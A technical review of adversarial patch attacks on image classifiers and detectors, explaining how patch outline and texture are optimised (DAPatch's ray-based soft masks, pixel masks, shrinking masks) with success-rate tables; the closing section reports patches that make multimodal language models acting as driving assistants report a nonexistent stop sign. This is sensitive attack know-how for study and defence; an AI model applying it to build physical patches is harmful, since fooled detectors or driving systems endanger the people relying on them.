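# Adversarial patches with optimised shape and texture: methods, area limits and effect on image classifiers

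## What is an adversarial patch, and why might its outline matter?

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image, or a printed sticker placed in a scene, whose pixels an attacker chooses to make an image classifier give a wrong answer. An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "banana" or "toaster". Patches are a type of adversarial example, an input that an attacker alters to change a model's output. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies them as evasion attacks, which alter the input to a trained model rather than its training.

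Most research on adversarial examples concerns changes that are spread over the whole image and too faint for a person to notice. In a patch attack, as Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, the attacker can set pixels to any value inside a confined region but can't change any outside it. They consider this the more practical model of a physical attack, since a person with a sticker or paint can alter one object but not every pixel that a camera records.

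For years, research on adversarial patches focused on the pattern inside the patch. In 2022, Chen, Li and colleagues pointed out in *Shape Matters* that earlier attacks had fixed the outline in advance, usually as a circle or a rectangle, and asked what an attacker gains by choosing the outline as well.

### The patch equation

A colour image is an array of numbers, three for each pixel, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. Call the image x. The attacker supplies two more arrays of the same size: a texture, δ, which holds the new pixel values, and a mask, M, which is 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 everywhere else. The patched image is

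x_adv = δ · M + x · (1 − M)

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where M is 1 the second term vanishes and the texture replaces the photograph. Where M is 0 the first term vanishes and the photograph stays as it was. The number of pixels where M is 1 gives the patch's area, and their arrangement gives both its outline and its position.

Attackers normally use gradient-based optimisation to find a good texture. They start from random noise, paste it into the image, run the result through the network and compute a loss, a single number that scores the output. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The attacker wants to raise this loss, which is about 0.03 when that probability is 97 per cent and about 4.6 when it is 1 per cent. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each value in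 the texture raises the loss. The attacker moves each value a small step in that direction, clips any value outside the permitted range, and repeats the process a hundred to several thousand times.

This procedure does not work on the mask. Gradient methods apply directly to images because pixel values vary continuously, as NIST notes, but each mask entry is either 0 or 1, so a small step away from 0 does not give a valid mask. Chen and colleagues designed Deformable Adversarial Patch (DAPatch) to get round this problem.

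An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, which is much harder. In tests by Chen and colleagues on ResNet-152, a standard network, a circular patch covering about 1 per cent of the image succeeded in 74.4 per cent of untargeted attacks, but in 8.8 per cent when the target was the label that the network had ranked last.

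Computing a gradient requires white-box access, meaning full access to the model's parameters. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) works under that restriction by random search. It changes the patch at random, queries the model, and keeps the change if the score improves. Most of the evidence on patch shape comes from white-box tests, which assume an unusually well-informed attacker but come closer to measuring the worst case.

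The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test images on which it succeeds, but definitions vary. Croce and colleagues distinguish the success rate, measured only on images the model classified correctly before the attack, from robust error, which counts every image misclassified after it. Chen and colleagues define ASR as the classification error rate. For the ordinary networks they tested, the error rate was zero before the attack, so the choice of definition made no difference. For one network with special robustness training, it was 33.4 per cent before any patch was placed.

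### Early patches with fixed outlines

Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, trace the trained patch back to *Adversarial Patch* by Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017). The 2017 patch was universal, meaning that one texture worked on many different images. In the best-known demonstration, a network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 per cent confidence, but "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence when there was a printed sticker beside the banana.

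To make the texture robust, Brown and colleagues pasted it into many training images at random positions, sizes and rotations, and optimised its average effect. Their method allowed a mask of any shape, but they fixed the shape before training and optimised only the texture. One version had the outline of a peace sign and a tie-dye pattern so that people would take it for decoration, but this disguised patch needed more area to have the same effect.

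Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, read earlier results as showing that a white-box patch had to cover about 10 per cent of the image to work in about 90 per cent of the tested conditions, and that a disguised patch had to cover about 35 per cent. They then investigated how small a patch could be if it only had to work digitally, not in print. Their patch was a square of visible noise measuring 42 × 42 pixels in a 299 × 299 pixel image, or about 2 per cent of the area. They placed it near a corner to keep it off the main object.

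Karmon and colleagues first optimised a separate square for each combination of image, target label and position, allowing pixel values outside the valid range for an image. The attack succeeded in 79 per cent of cases when success required at least 90 per cent confidence in the target label, 91 per cent when the target label only had to rank first, and 98 per cent when any wrong label counted. Shifting one of these squares by a single pixel restored the original label. They then trained squares to work across images and positions. With valid pixel values, these squares made the target label rank first in 74.1 per cent of attempts on new images.

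The two groups disagreed about why patches work. Brown and colleagues argued that a classifier must choose one label for the whole scene, so a patch works by being more salient than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by adjusting patched images, with changes allowed anywhere, until the classifier gave the correct label again, then checking where the changes were. Often as much of the change was outside the patch as inside it, and in some images the patch barely changed. Without an agreed explanation, it is hard to predict whether a patch's outline should matter, so this has to be tested by experiment.

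### From per cent to pixels

An area budget is the largest share of the image that a patch may cover. Experiments on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, commonly use images of 224 × 224 pixels, which makes 50,176 pixels in all. The budgets that recur in work on patch shape correspond to these squares:

| Area budget | Side of square (pixels) | Pixels covered | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
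| 0.5% | 16 | 256 | 0.51% |
| 1% | 22 | 484 | 0.96% |
| 2% | 32 | 1,024 | 2.04% |
| 3% | 39 | 1,521 | 3.03% |
| 5% | 50 | 2,500 | 4.98% |

Area grows with the square of the side, so a square patch covering 2 per cent of an image is only twice as wide as one covering 0.5 per cent. The share a patch covers also depends on the size of the image. The 42-pixel square of Karmon and colleagues covers 2 per cent of their larger images but would cover 3.5 per cent of a 224 × 224 one. Because patches are made of whole pixels, they rarely match an area budget exactly. The circle that Chen and colleagues compared with the 22-pixel square covers 1.05 per cent of the image, about 45 pixels more than the square, which is enough to make a close comparison less reliable.

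A patch's shape matters because its area is limited. Chiang and colleagues observe that an attacker who may repaint a whole square can also leave some of its pixels unchanged, so no shape that fits inside a square can beat that square if both carry the best possible texture. A freely chosen outline can beat the square only at equal area, by giving up some pixels inside the square to cover others outside it.

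### Two reasons to expect an effect

People recognise objects largely by shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs), the standard design for image classifiers at the time, do the same. People and networks classified 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9 per cent of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1 per cent of those from ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152.

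Chen and colleagues cite this finding as part of their motivation. They reason that the pixel values in a patch act as a kind of texture, and that attackers had neglected shape, the other main cue. Taken at face value, though, the finding weakens their argument, because if networks attend mostly to texture, an attacker who controls the texture already controls most of what influences the classification.

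Later work strengthens the case for shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the conflict images spread the texture cue over the background as well as the object, and that the supposed texture still contained pieces of contour. They instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy when they smoothed away fine texture. It kept 83 per cent when they cut the images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the shapes of parts, it kept only 28 per cent. Modern training raised that last figure to 62 per cent, so the dependence on the shapes of parts is not built into the architecture.

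The tiles were about 75 pixels wide in the coarser grid and 37 in the finer one, so most of the damage came from breaking up structure between those two sizes. A square patch covering 3 per cent of the image is 39 pixels wide and only just reaches that range, while a longer, thinner patch of equal area would extend well into it. Karmon and colleagues found a similar hint that size matters. Their small square patches made the network classify photographs of a banana as "baseball" 98 per cent of the time, but as "volcano" only 6 per cent, and they guessed that labels which depend on global structure are harder to fake in a small space. Both findings are only indirect evidence that a patch's outline matters, because they concern the shapes of objects that a network has learned to recognise, and the outline of a foreign patch may not affect the network in the same way.

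The outline might also matter because some pixels influence the output more than others, and a flexible outline can place a fixed number of pixels where they have the most influence. Results from Croce and colleagues suggest that placement can matter a great deal. Their black-box attack, which could change 50 pixels anywhere in the image (0.1 per cent of the total), raised the error of a ResNet to 95.8 per cent. Their best black-box attack with a 20 × 20 square, which has eight times as many pixels and could also choose its position, succeeded on 79.5 per cent of images. The first figure includes images that the network already misclassified, but excluding them would not close the gap.

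However, a patch has to be one connected piece, and nobody could print scattered pixels on a sticker. It is unclear how much of the advantage remains when the pixels must be connected. Changing a patch's outline can also change its position. A patch that grows on one side and shrinks on the other has in effect moved, so some of the apparent benefit of shape may come from location, and a square patch could have gained that benefit by moving.

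### The case for area alone

The number of pixels may matter far more than their arrangement. In the *Appendix* to their paper, Chen, Li and colleagues tested fixed shapes for comparison. Against ResNet-152, an untargeted circular patch succeeded on 44.8 per cent of images at an area limit of 0.5 per cent, on 74.4 per cent at 1 per cent, on 91.2 per cent at 2 per cent and on 99.7 per cent at 5 per cent. Doubling the limit from 0.5 to 1 per cent thus raised the success rate by about 30 points, while replacing the circle with a square of similar area changed it by at most 3.4 points. That largest difference occurred at the 1 per cent limit, where the circle had 45 more pixels than the square.

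This comparison is limited because circles and squares are both compact, unoptimised shapes, far more like each other than like an outline that an algorithm has fitted to one image and one network. The figures do show that any gain from a better shape in untargeted attacks on such a network must appear at small budgets, because at 5 per cent the circle already fails on only 3 images in 1,000.

In *Area is all you need*, Niederhut (2023) reviewed attacks that hide a person from an object detector, which, unlike a classifier, locates things in a scene as well as naming them. Reported success had risen with the size of the printed pattern, and Niederhut suggested that size explained the rise better than the refinements credited in each new paper.

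A direct test on printed T-shirts only partly supported this argument. One pattern hid its wearer in 43 per cent of video frames when printed large and in 22 per cent when printed small, as the argument predicts. A second pattern, which Niederhut had optimised for a smaller size, hid the wearer in 2 per cent of frames when small and in none when large. The test involved one wearer and about 200 frames per shirt, but two patches of equal area differed by 43 percentage points, so area cannot be the whole explanation for detectors. The patches differed in texture and in the size at which they had been trained, while the outline was always a rectangle. To isolate the effect of the outline, an experiment has to vary it while holding the pixel count, the position and the effort spent on the texture constant, with a pixel count small enough that ordinary shapes often fail.

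## How can a patch's outline be optimised together with its texture?

An experiment of that kind needs a way to improve an outline in small steps, as attackers already improve a texture. This is difficult because a shape is continuous while a neural network takes in a grid of separate pixels, as *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (Wang, Yong and colleagues, 2025) explains. An attacker therefore needs a set of adjustable numbers that can describe many different outlines. They also need a differentiable mapping, which is a formula that turns those numbers into pixel values smoothly enough to have a useful gradient. In DAPatch, the numbers are the lengths of rays from a central point, and the mapping is a softened version of the mask.

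### Why a hard mask blocks learning

If a circular patch has a radius of 20 pixels, a pixel 20 pixels to the right of its centre and 4 pixels above it is 20.4 pixels from the centre, so it lies just outside the patch and its mask value is 0. If the attacker increases the radius to 20.1 or 20.3, the mask value is still 0 and that part of the image stays the same. At 20.4 the value jumps to 1. The gradient of the mask value with respect to the radius is therefore zero at every radius except 20.4, where it is undefined. Every other pixel's mask value also jumps at a single radius, so the gradient does not show whether the patch should grow or shrink.

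Computer graphics has the same problem with rasterisation, the step that converts triangles into pixels. *Learning to Rasterize Differentiably* (Wu, Mailee and colleagues, 2022) traces it to the step function that programs apply at the edge of each triangle. The usual remedy is to replace the step with a steep but smooth curve. *Soft Rasterizer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019), a method for recovering three-dimensional shapes from photographs, gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 for each triangle. The value is above 0.5 inside the triangle, below 0.5 outside it and exactly 0.5 on the edge. One parameter controls how blurred the edge is, and as it approaches zero, the soft triangle turns into the ordinary hard-edged one.

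*Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024) describes the same obstacle for patches that attack networks estimating distances from a single photograph.

As Wu and colleagues point out, the soft version is a different function from the hard one, so the optimiser is solving a slightly different problem. The method works only if a good solution to the soft problem is also good for the hard one. This matters for patches because a sticker either covers a point or does not, so the final mask has to be hard.

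### From ray lengths to a mask

Chen and colleagues choose a centre, O, at random and keep it fixed throughout the attack. They draw R rays from O at equal angles, Δθ = 2π/R. They usually use 36 rays, spaced 10 degrees apart. Each ray has its own length, and straight lines joining the ends of neighbouring rays form a polygon, which is the patch's outline. The shape therefore depends on 36 numbers instead of one for every pixel.

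The ends of each pair of neighbouring rays form a triangle with O, and these triangles fill the polygon. The program must decide whether each pixel C is inside the outline. The direction from O to C determines which two rays C lies between, and since the rays' angles never change, the program can work this out in advance.

Those two rays end at A and B, and the line AB forms the outer edge of the triangle. The line from O through C, extended if necessary, meets AB at D. |CO| is the distance from the centre to the pixel, and |DO| is the distance from the centre to the edge in the same direction. The pixel is inside the patch if |CO|/|DO| is less than 1 and outside if it is more than 1.

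Chen and colleagues find D by solving the equations of the two lines. Comparing the areas of triangles gives the same distance as a single formula. If the two rays have lengths a and b, and φ is the angle between the first ray and OC, then

|DO| = a · b · sin Δθ / (a · sin φ + b · sin(Δθ − φ))

This distance changes smoothly when either ray changes length, so the ratio does too. What remains is to convert the ratio into a mask value without a jump. DAPatch uses

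M(C) = Φ(|CO|/|DO|), where Φ(x) = (tanh(λ(x − 1)) + 1)/2 and λ = −100

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Adding 1 and halving the result changes this range to 0 to 1. Because λ is negative, the mask value falls from 1 to 0 as the ratio passes 1. The magnitude of λ determines how steeply it falls.

Liu and colleagues used the same type of curve, but applied it to a pixel's distance from the nearest edge, whereas DAPatch applies it to the ratio of two distances from the centre, O. A difference of 1 per cent in the ratio corresponds to half a pixel where the edge is 50 pixels from O, but to a tenth of a pixel where it is 10 pixels away. The soft rim of the patch is therefore wider on its long arms than in its dents.

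### A worked example

In the simplest case, four rays of length 50 point right, up, left and down, and the outline is a square standing on one corner. A pixel 27 pixels to the right of the centre and 27 above it lies between the right and upward rays.

The edge between those two rays runs from (50, 0) to (0, 50), and the line from the centre through the pixel crosses it at (25, 25). The ratio is 27/25 = 1.08, so the pixel is 8 per cent farther from the centre than that crossing point and lies outside the patch. Its mask value is (tanh(−8) + 1)/2, which is about 0.0000001, or effectively 0.

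If the ray that points right then grows to 60 and the others stay the same, the edge runs from (60, 0) to (0, 50), and the line through the pixel meets it at about (27.3, 27.3). The ratio falls to 27/27.27 = 0.99, so the pixel is just inside the patch. Its mask value is (tanh(1) + 1)/2, or about 0.88.

When two neighbouring rays are at right angles, the formula for |DO| becomes simple. For a pixel x pixels to the right of the centre and y pixels up, the ratio is x/a + y/b, where a and b are the lengths of the right and upward rays. In the example, lengthening the right ray from 50 to 60 pixels changes the ratio from 27/50 + 27/50 = 1.08 to 27/60 + 27/50 = 0.99. The expression contains only these two rays, so changing the left or downward ray does not affect this pixel.

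Where the mask value is 0.88, the pixel in the patched image is 88 per cent texture and 12 per cent photograph. A hard mask would have contained only the values 0 and 1.

### Which pixels carry the gradient

The mask is now smooth everywhere, but for most pixels it is still almost flat. The slope of Φ is (λ/2) / cosh²(λ(x − 1)), where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, a function that equals 1 at zero and grows rapidly on both sides. The slope is largest at the boundary and falls off quickly:

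| Ratio \|CO\|/\|DO\| | Mask value | Size of slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.88 | 21 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 1.01 | 0.12 | 21 |
| 1.02 | 0.02 | 3.5 |
| 1.05 | 0.00005 | 0.009 |
| 1.08 | 0.0000001 | 0.00002 |

In the worked example, the gradient of the pixel's mask value with respect to ray length is about 0.0000002 per pixel when the ray is 50 pixels long. It is about 0.16, roughly 650,000 times as large, when the ray is 60 pixels long. The pixel therefore has almost no influence on the ray until the outline is close to it.

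The slope drops below 1 per cent of its peak once a pixel is about 3 per cent of the radius inside or outside the boundary. For a circular patch covering 2 per cent of a 224 × 224 image, the radius is 18 pixels, so that distance is about half a pixel. Nearly all the information about how to change the outline therefore comes from a ring about one pixel wide.

In the patch equation, raising the mask value of a pixel in that ring moves its colour from that of the photograph towards that of the texture. If this change raises the loss, the pixel contributes to lengthening the two rays beside it, and if it lowers the loss, to shortening them. The program adds up these contributions for each ray to determine which way it moves.

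The search for a better outline is therefore local. If covering a region 15 pixels away would greatly improve the attack, the gradient will not reflect that benefit until the outline has grown almost that far, and the outline will grow in that direction only if each step also raises the loss. The final shape may so depend on the initial outline, which Chen and colleagues always set to a circle.

### The joint loop

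The attack runs for 100 iterations. In Chen and colleagues' settings, the first 69 optimise the outline and texture together. In each of them, the program

1. computes the soft mask from the current ray lengths;
2. combines the texture with the original photograph, using the patch equation;
3. runs the result through the network and computes the loss, which includes a penalty if the patch is over its area limit;
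4. moves each texture value one step in the direction that the gradient indicates, and clips it to the valid range;
5. lengthens or shortens each ray by 1 pixel in the same way, but never to less than 1 pixel.

Steps 4 and 5 use only the sign of the gradient. Each iteration changes every texture value by 8 brightness levels out of 255, so a value can cross the whole range in 32 iterations. A ray can grow by at most 69 pixels, which is more than enough for patches of this size. Using the sign also compensates for the flatness of the mask, because a ray whose nearby pixels give only a faint gradient still moves a full pixel unless the gradient is exactly zero. However, a ray cannot settle between whole pixels, so when it is close to the best position, it keeps stepping back and forth across it.

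The texture array covers the whole image, including the parts that the mask hides. In the published algorithm, the texture step uses the gradient with respect to the patched image, which exists at every pixel. Hidden texture values therefore also change, in the direction that would raise the loss if they were visible. When the outline expands, the newly uncovered pixels already have values that suit the attack rather than random noise.

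The equation in the main paper pastes each new patch onto the previous patched image, but the algorithm in the appendix pastes it onto the original photograph. Only the appendix version keeps the attack within its mask, because the equation would leave strips of old texture wherever the outline had moved inward.

At iteration 70, the program makes the mask binary and stops changing the outline. With a cut-off at one half, the pixel in the worked example would go from 0.88 to 1. Making the mask binary slightly changes the patched image, because the texture had adapted to a partly transparent rim. The last 30 iterations adjust the texture to the binary mask, in steps of one brightness level instead of eight. No value can change by more than 30 levels, so these iterations can only refine the pattern.

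### How much the settings matter

Chen and colleagues tested five values of λ on three networks, using untargeted attacks with a 2 per cent area limit. The networks were MobileNet v2 (a small convolutional network for phones), ViT-B/16 (a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of square tiles) and ResNet-152. The second column of the table below gives the area of the soft rim (pixels with mask values between 0.12 and 0.88) as a share of the patch's area. This share follows from the formula for Φ and is the same for any outline the rays can form.

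| λ | Soft rim | ASR, MobileNet v2 | ASR, ViT-B/16 | ASR, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 40% | 89.9% | 75.5% | 77.1% |
| −50 | 8% | 94.9% | 88.9% | 86.8% |
| −100 | 4% | 97.6% | 95.0% | 93.1% |
| −300 | 1.3% | 93.6% | 86.1% | 84.0% |
| −500 | 0.8% | 92.6% | 84.8% | 83.1% |

The success rate peaks when λ is −100 on all three networks, and the size of the rim may explain this. A patch at the 2 per cent limit has about 1,000 pixels. When λ is −10, about 400 pixels are partly transparent, so making the mask binary changes the image a lot, and only 30 small steps remain to correct the texture. When λ is −500, only about 8 pixels along the whole outline respond strongly to a change in shape, which is too few to guide 36 rays. When λ is −100, about 40 pixels respond strongly, or roughly one for each ray.

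Other uses of soft masks show a similar sensitivity. Wu and colleagues argue that no single degree of softness is best for every graphics task, and they train a small network to choose the softening curve for each type of task.

DAPatch's success rate is sensitive to λ, which is a reason for caution about the method. On ResNet-152, changing λ from −100 to −50 or −300 lowers the rate by 6 to 9 percentage points, more than DAPatch's lead over a plain circle. The circle succeeded on 91.2 per cent of images at this area limit, so DAPatch beat it only at λ = −100. The same is true of the other two networks. The ablation does not report patch areas, and part of the drop at other values of λ might come from smaller patches.

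The success rates at −100 are also identical to those in the paper's main results, which suggests that Chen and colleagues chose λ using the same images they used to measure the attack. This would slightly favour DAPatch in the comparison, because a fixed circle has no such parameter to tune. However, the same value was best on all three networks, so luck on one network can't explain the choice.

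Chen and colleagues chose 36 rays for efficiency. At an area limit of 0.5 per cent, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher with 36 rays than with 20. The gain levelled off at about 120 rays, where the attack was only slightly better than with 36 but took more than twice as long.

The pixel grid probably accounts for much of this levelling off. A circle covering 0.5 per cent of the image has a circumference of about 56 pixels, so the ends of 20 rays are 2.8 pixels apart, those of 36 rays 1.6 pixels, and those of 120 rays half a pixel. More than 120 rays would describe details too fine for the image to show. Larger patches and patches with long arms would benefit more from extra rays, because the outline is much coarser far from the centre. At 40 pixels from the centre, the ends of 36 rays are 7 pixels apart.

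Chen and colleagues also varied when the outline stops changing, using MobileNet v2. The attack worked best when this happened about 70 per cent of the way through the run. The timing had a large effect on small patches but little on large ones, as expected, since almost every attack on this network succeeds at the larger area limits. Switching early leaves less time to find a good outline, while switching late leaves less time to adapt the texture to the hard mask. The switch also reduces the texture step from eight levels to one, so the ablation does not separate the benefit of the smaller step from that of the hard mask.

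### Star-shaped outlines and the multi-anchor version

With one length per ray, DAPatch can produce only star-shaped outlines, in which each ray from the centre crosses the boundary exactly once. These include a wide range of shapes, such as five-pointed stars, squares, long needles and splashes with dents between their arms. DAPatch cannot produce a ring, because a ray from the hole in the middle would cross the boundary twice. It also cannot produce hooks, spirals or most letters of the alphabet.

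The restriction is useful because it ensures that the patch is always a single connected piece without holes. The fixed centre must stay inside the patch but need not stay in its middle, so DAPatch can still shift the patch's position to some extent.

Work on ordinary objects gives some idea of how restrictive star-shaped outlines are. In *PolarMask*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2019) traced the objects in photographs using one centre and 36 rays. Where a ray crossed an outline more than once, they kept the longest distance, which fills in any gap nearer the centre. They found that with enough rays of the correct length, the traced shapes overlapped the true ones by more than 90 per cent, with no further improvement beyond 120 rays. Most everyday objects therefore lose little when reduced to star shapes. However, the best outline for an attack might look unlike an everyday object, so this result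 does not show how much DAPatch loses by using star shapes.

Chen and colleagues tested that directly with a multi-anchor version, which gives each ray several lengths instead of one. The first length is r⁽⁰⁾, and each later one adds a margin to the one before:

r⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁾ + e⁽ⁱ⁾

The attack optimises the margins, e, along with the first length. With three anchors, a ray might have boundary points at 10, 15 and 20 pixels from the centre. If filled and empty bands alternate, the patch covers the first 10 pixels, leaves the next 5 uncovered and covers the last 5. The equations do not specify which bands to fill, but the resulting patches have hollow interiors and rays that cross the outline several times. If the bands alternate, a gap that ran all the way round would split the patch into a central piece and a separate ring, which would be harder to apply as a sticker.

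The extra freedom brought only a small improvement. The table compares success rates for one anchor and three, in untargeted attacks at four area limits:

| Network | Anchors | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v2 | 1 | 65.8% | 88.9% | 97.6% | 99.4% |
| MobileNet v2 | 3 | 67.8% | 89.3% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1 | 56.9% | 80.9% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 3 | 57.0% | 80.2% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
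| ResNet-152 | 1 | 52.2% | 78.8% | 93.1% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 3 | 53.2% | 82.3% | 94.5% | 99.4% |

Three anchors did better than one in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by between 0.1 and 3.5 points, and slightly worse in the other. Each rate comes from 1,000 images, so several of these differences amount to fewer than 15 images, but the direction is consistent. The average areas were almost the same. The gain is small either because star-shaped outlines already provide most of the benefit of a free shape, or because 100 iterations of local search are not enough to exploit a more complicated one, and these results do not show which. Chen and colleagues use a single anchor in nearly all their other experiments.

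In *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe DAPatch as strictly limited to star-shaped polygons, which is correct for one anchor but overlooks the multi-anchor version. They instead describe the outline as a sum of waves, which can represent any closed curve.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, find the shapes that rays produce too sharp and unnatural, and their own method moves points on the outline freely instead. DAPatch produces sharp shapes because its loss contains the classification error and the area penalty, but no term that keeps neighbouring rays at similar lengths, so one ray can grow into a spike while the next one shrinks.

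Yong and colleagues reproduced DAPatch as an attack on a detector that finds people in infrared images, where the patch is a piece of heat-blocking material. They concluded that its effect was concentrated in fine details along the edge, so small errors in cutting the material could ruin it. This evidence comes from a detector, and the attack tests the outline harder than the original did because the material appears uniformly cold, so the patch has no texture and must rely on its shape alone. They also used 100 rays instead of 36, which allows much finer edges. A textured patch with 36 rays may depend less on such details, but the method does not prevent it from developing them.

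## What other ways are there to describe and search for a shape?

The ray method can only produce star-shaped outlines, but it always keeps the patch in one piece, and the gradient shows which way each part of the outline should move. Other methods give each pixel its own mask value, which allows any shape but does not keep the patch in one piece. Others draw the outline as a smooth curve, and several search by trial and error instead of using gradients.

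Most of this work attacked object detectors rather than classifiers. Two of the methods are older than DAPatch, so they can be used to check Chen and colleagues' claim that earlier attacks fixed the patch's outline in advance.

### Rectangles with soft edges

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, set out to fool object detectors with patches so small and faint that a second network, trained to spot patches, would miss them. They kept the texture and the mask in separate layers, as in the patch equation, but added the texture to the photograph's pixels instead of replacing them. Choosing each mask pixel separately would have meant searching a huge number of on-off combinations, so they built the mask from ten upright rectangles, each with five adjustable numbers: two for its centre and one each for its width, height and strength.

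The mask fades at each edge along a cosine curve. For a rectangle 40 pixels wide, it keeps its full value up to 10 pixels from the centre line, drops to half at the nominal edge, 20 pixels out, and reaches zero at 30. This soft edge is 20 pixels wide, compared with about one pixel in DAPatch, so even pixels well away from the nominal edge contribute to the gradient. However, the finished patch keeps the soft edge, so it has no definite outline to cut along. The loss function calculates a rectangle's area as its width times its height, but the faded rectangle alters pixels over an area 2.25 times as large.

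The program repeats three updates 2,000 times. It moves and resizes the rectangles while the texture stays fixed, then adjusts their strengths, then updates the texture. Zhu and colleagues separated the updates because the best shape and the best texture depend on each other, which can make a simultaneous search unstable. DAPatch works while updating both at once, so not every attack needs separate updates.

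On Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, the attack hid 63.6 per cent of people with patches covering at most 10 per cent of each person. With the same attack loss, four rectangles in fixed places hid 36.0 per cent, and a single rectangle fixed in the centre hid 10.5 per cent. Increasing the number of movable rectangles from five to fifteen raised the share of people hidden from 22.4 to 68.5 per cent.

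The optimiser shrank some rectangles to nothing and kept the others apart, although it could have joined them into one complicated outline. Zhu and colleagues took this as a sign that spreading patches out saves more area than making their shapes more complex. Their loss may have encouraged this result, because it sums the rectangles' areas and so counts any overlap twice. Either way, much of the gain probably came from placement, and a single connected patch cannot be placed in several separate locations.

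### One value per pixel

A pixel mask can describe any shape. Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, used one to hide pedestrians from a detector that works on infrared images. Their patch is made of insulating material that looks almost uniformly grey in these images, so there is no texture to optimise. Each mask pixel on the person's body starts with a random value between 0 and 1, which gradient descent then adjusts.

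Left alone, this process produces scattered, partly transparent pixels. The loss therefore has three terms:

- The attack term is the detector's highest confidence that it has found a person.
- The binary term keeps the mask's total low and pulls values above a threshold towards 1.
- The aggregation term rewards pixels for clumping together.

To compute a pixel's aggregation score, the program counts the pairs of touching pixels among the pixel's eight neighbours in which the patch covers both. There can be at most 12 such pairs. It divides the count by 28, the number of pairs that eight neighbours can form, and multiplies the result by the pixel's own mask value. For mask values between 0 and 1, each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two values. The calculation is smooth, so gradients can pass through it.

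A pixel deep inside a solid patch scores 12/28, or 0.43, and one on a straight edge scores 6/28, or 0.21. A pixel in a straight line one pixel wide scores 0, even though the line is connected, because its two neighbours do not touch each other. Thick clumps therefore score higher than thin arms. The term depends only on each pixel's immediate neighbours, so two separate clumps can score as well as one.

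Wei and colleagues added the terms one at a time:

| Terms in the loss | ASR | Aggregation score | Appearance of the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 100% | 0.0057 | Speckled, like a QR code |
| Attack and binary | 99.6% | 0.0427 | Grainy dots |
| Attack, binary and aggregation | 93.6% | 0.4651 | A well-shaped patch |

The last score is higher than the published formula allows for mask values between 0 and 1, so the scores probably use a different scale and are only comparable with each other.

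Making the pixels clump together thus lowered the success rate by 6 percentage points, so in this test most of the advantage of scattered pixels survived when they had to form a solid patch. The true loss could be larger, because the scattered mask succeeded every time and the test couldn't measure how much stronger it was. The ablation also doesn't report patch areas, so the solid patches may have been larger or smaller than the scattered ones.

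A pixel mask can end up anywhere on the person, so the same search determines both shape and location. Wei and colleagues tested the two separately, and location mattered about as much as shape for this detector. The optimised shape at its optimised location succeeded 93.6 per cent of the time. Five plain shapes, such as a square and a triangle, succeeded 54.2 per cent of the time on average at that same location, and the optimised shape succeeded 59.7 per cent of the time at five random locations. Plain shapes at random locations never succeeded.

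### A mask that shrinks

In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) kept the patch together by cleaning up the mask directly. They attacked multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. The models were acting as driving assistants, and the researchers tried to make them report a stop sign that was not there.

The attack starts with a potential field, an array with one number for each pixel. At first it is a smooth hill with a height of 1 at its centre, which sits on a surface where somebody could plausibly attach a patch. The mask covers every pixel where the field is above a threshold. At each step, the program

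1. computes how much the attack would gain from a higher mask value at each pixel;
2. raises the field wherever the gain is positive;
3. raises the threshold by 0.002, from a starting value of 0.6;
4. forms a new mask, fills its holes, smooths its edges and deletes small detached pieces.

The rising threshold makes the patch shrink. Without the gradient, the mask would shrink evenly and vanish, because the threshold would pass the original peak after 200 steps. The gradient keeps the parts of the patch that help the attack above the threshold for longer. The shrinking stops once the patch covers at most 14,400 pixels, which is 1 per cent of a 1600 × 900 image.

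The threshold has no useful gradient, so the method uses the gradient only as a guide to where the field should rise. In the published algorithm, the texture starts as a copy of the photograph and changes only inside the mask. Outside the mask, the texture and the photograph remain identical, so adding a pixel there to the mask would not change the image, and the gradient at that pixel is zero. The method can therefore remove parts of the starting region from the mask but can hardly extend the mask beyond it. DAPatch avoids this problem by also updating the hidden texture outside the mask.

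Guo and colleagues compared the shaped patch with a fixed square of 120 × 120 pixels, using the same loss:

| Model | Fixed square | Optimised mask |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 34.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 37.9% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.3% | 14.5% |
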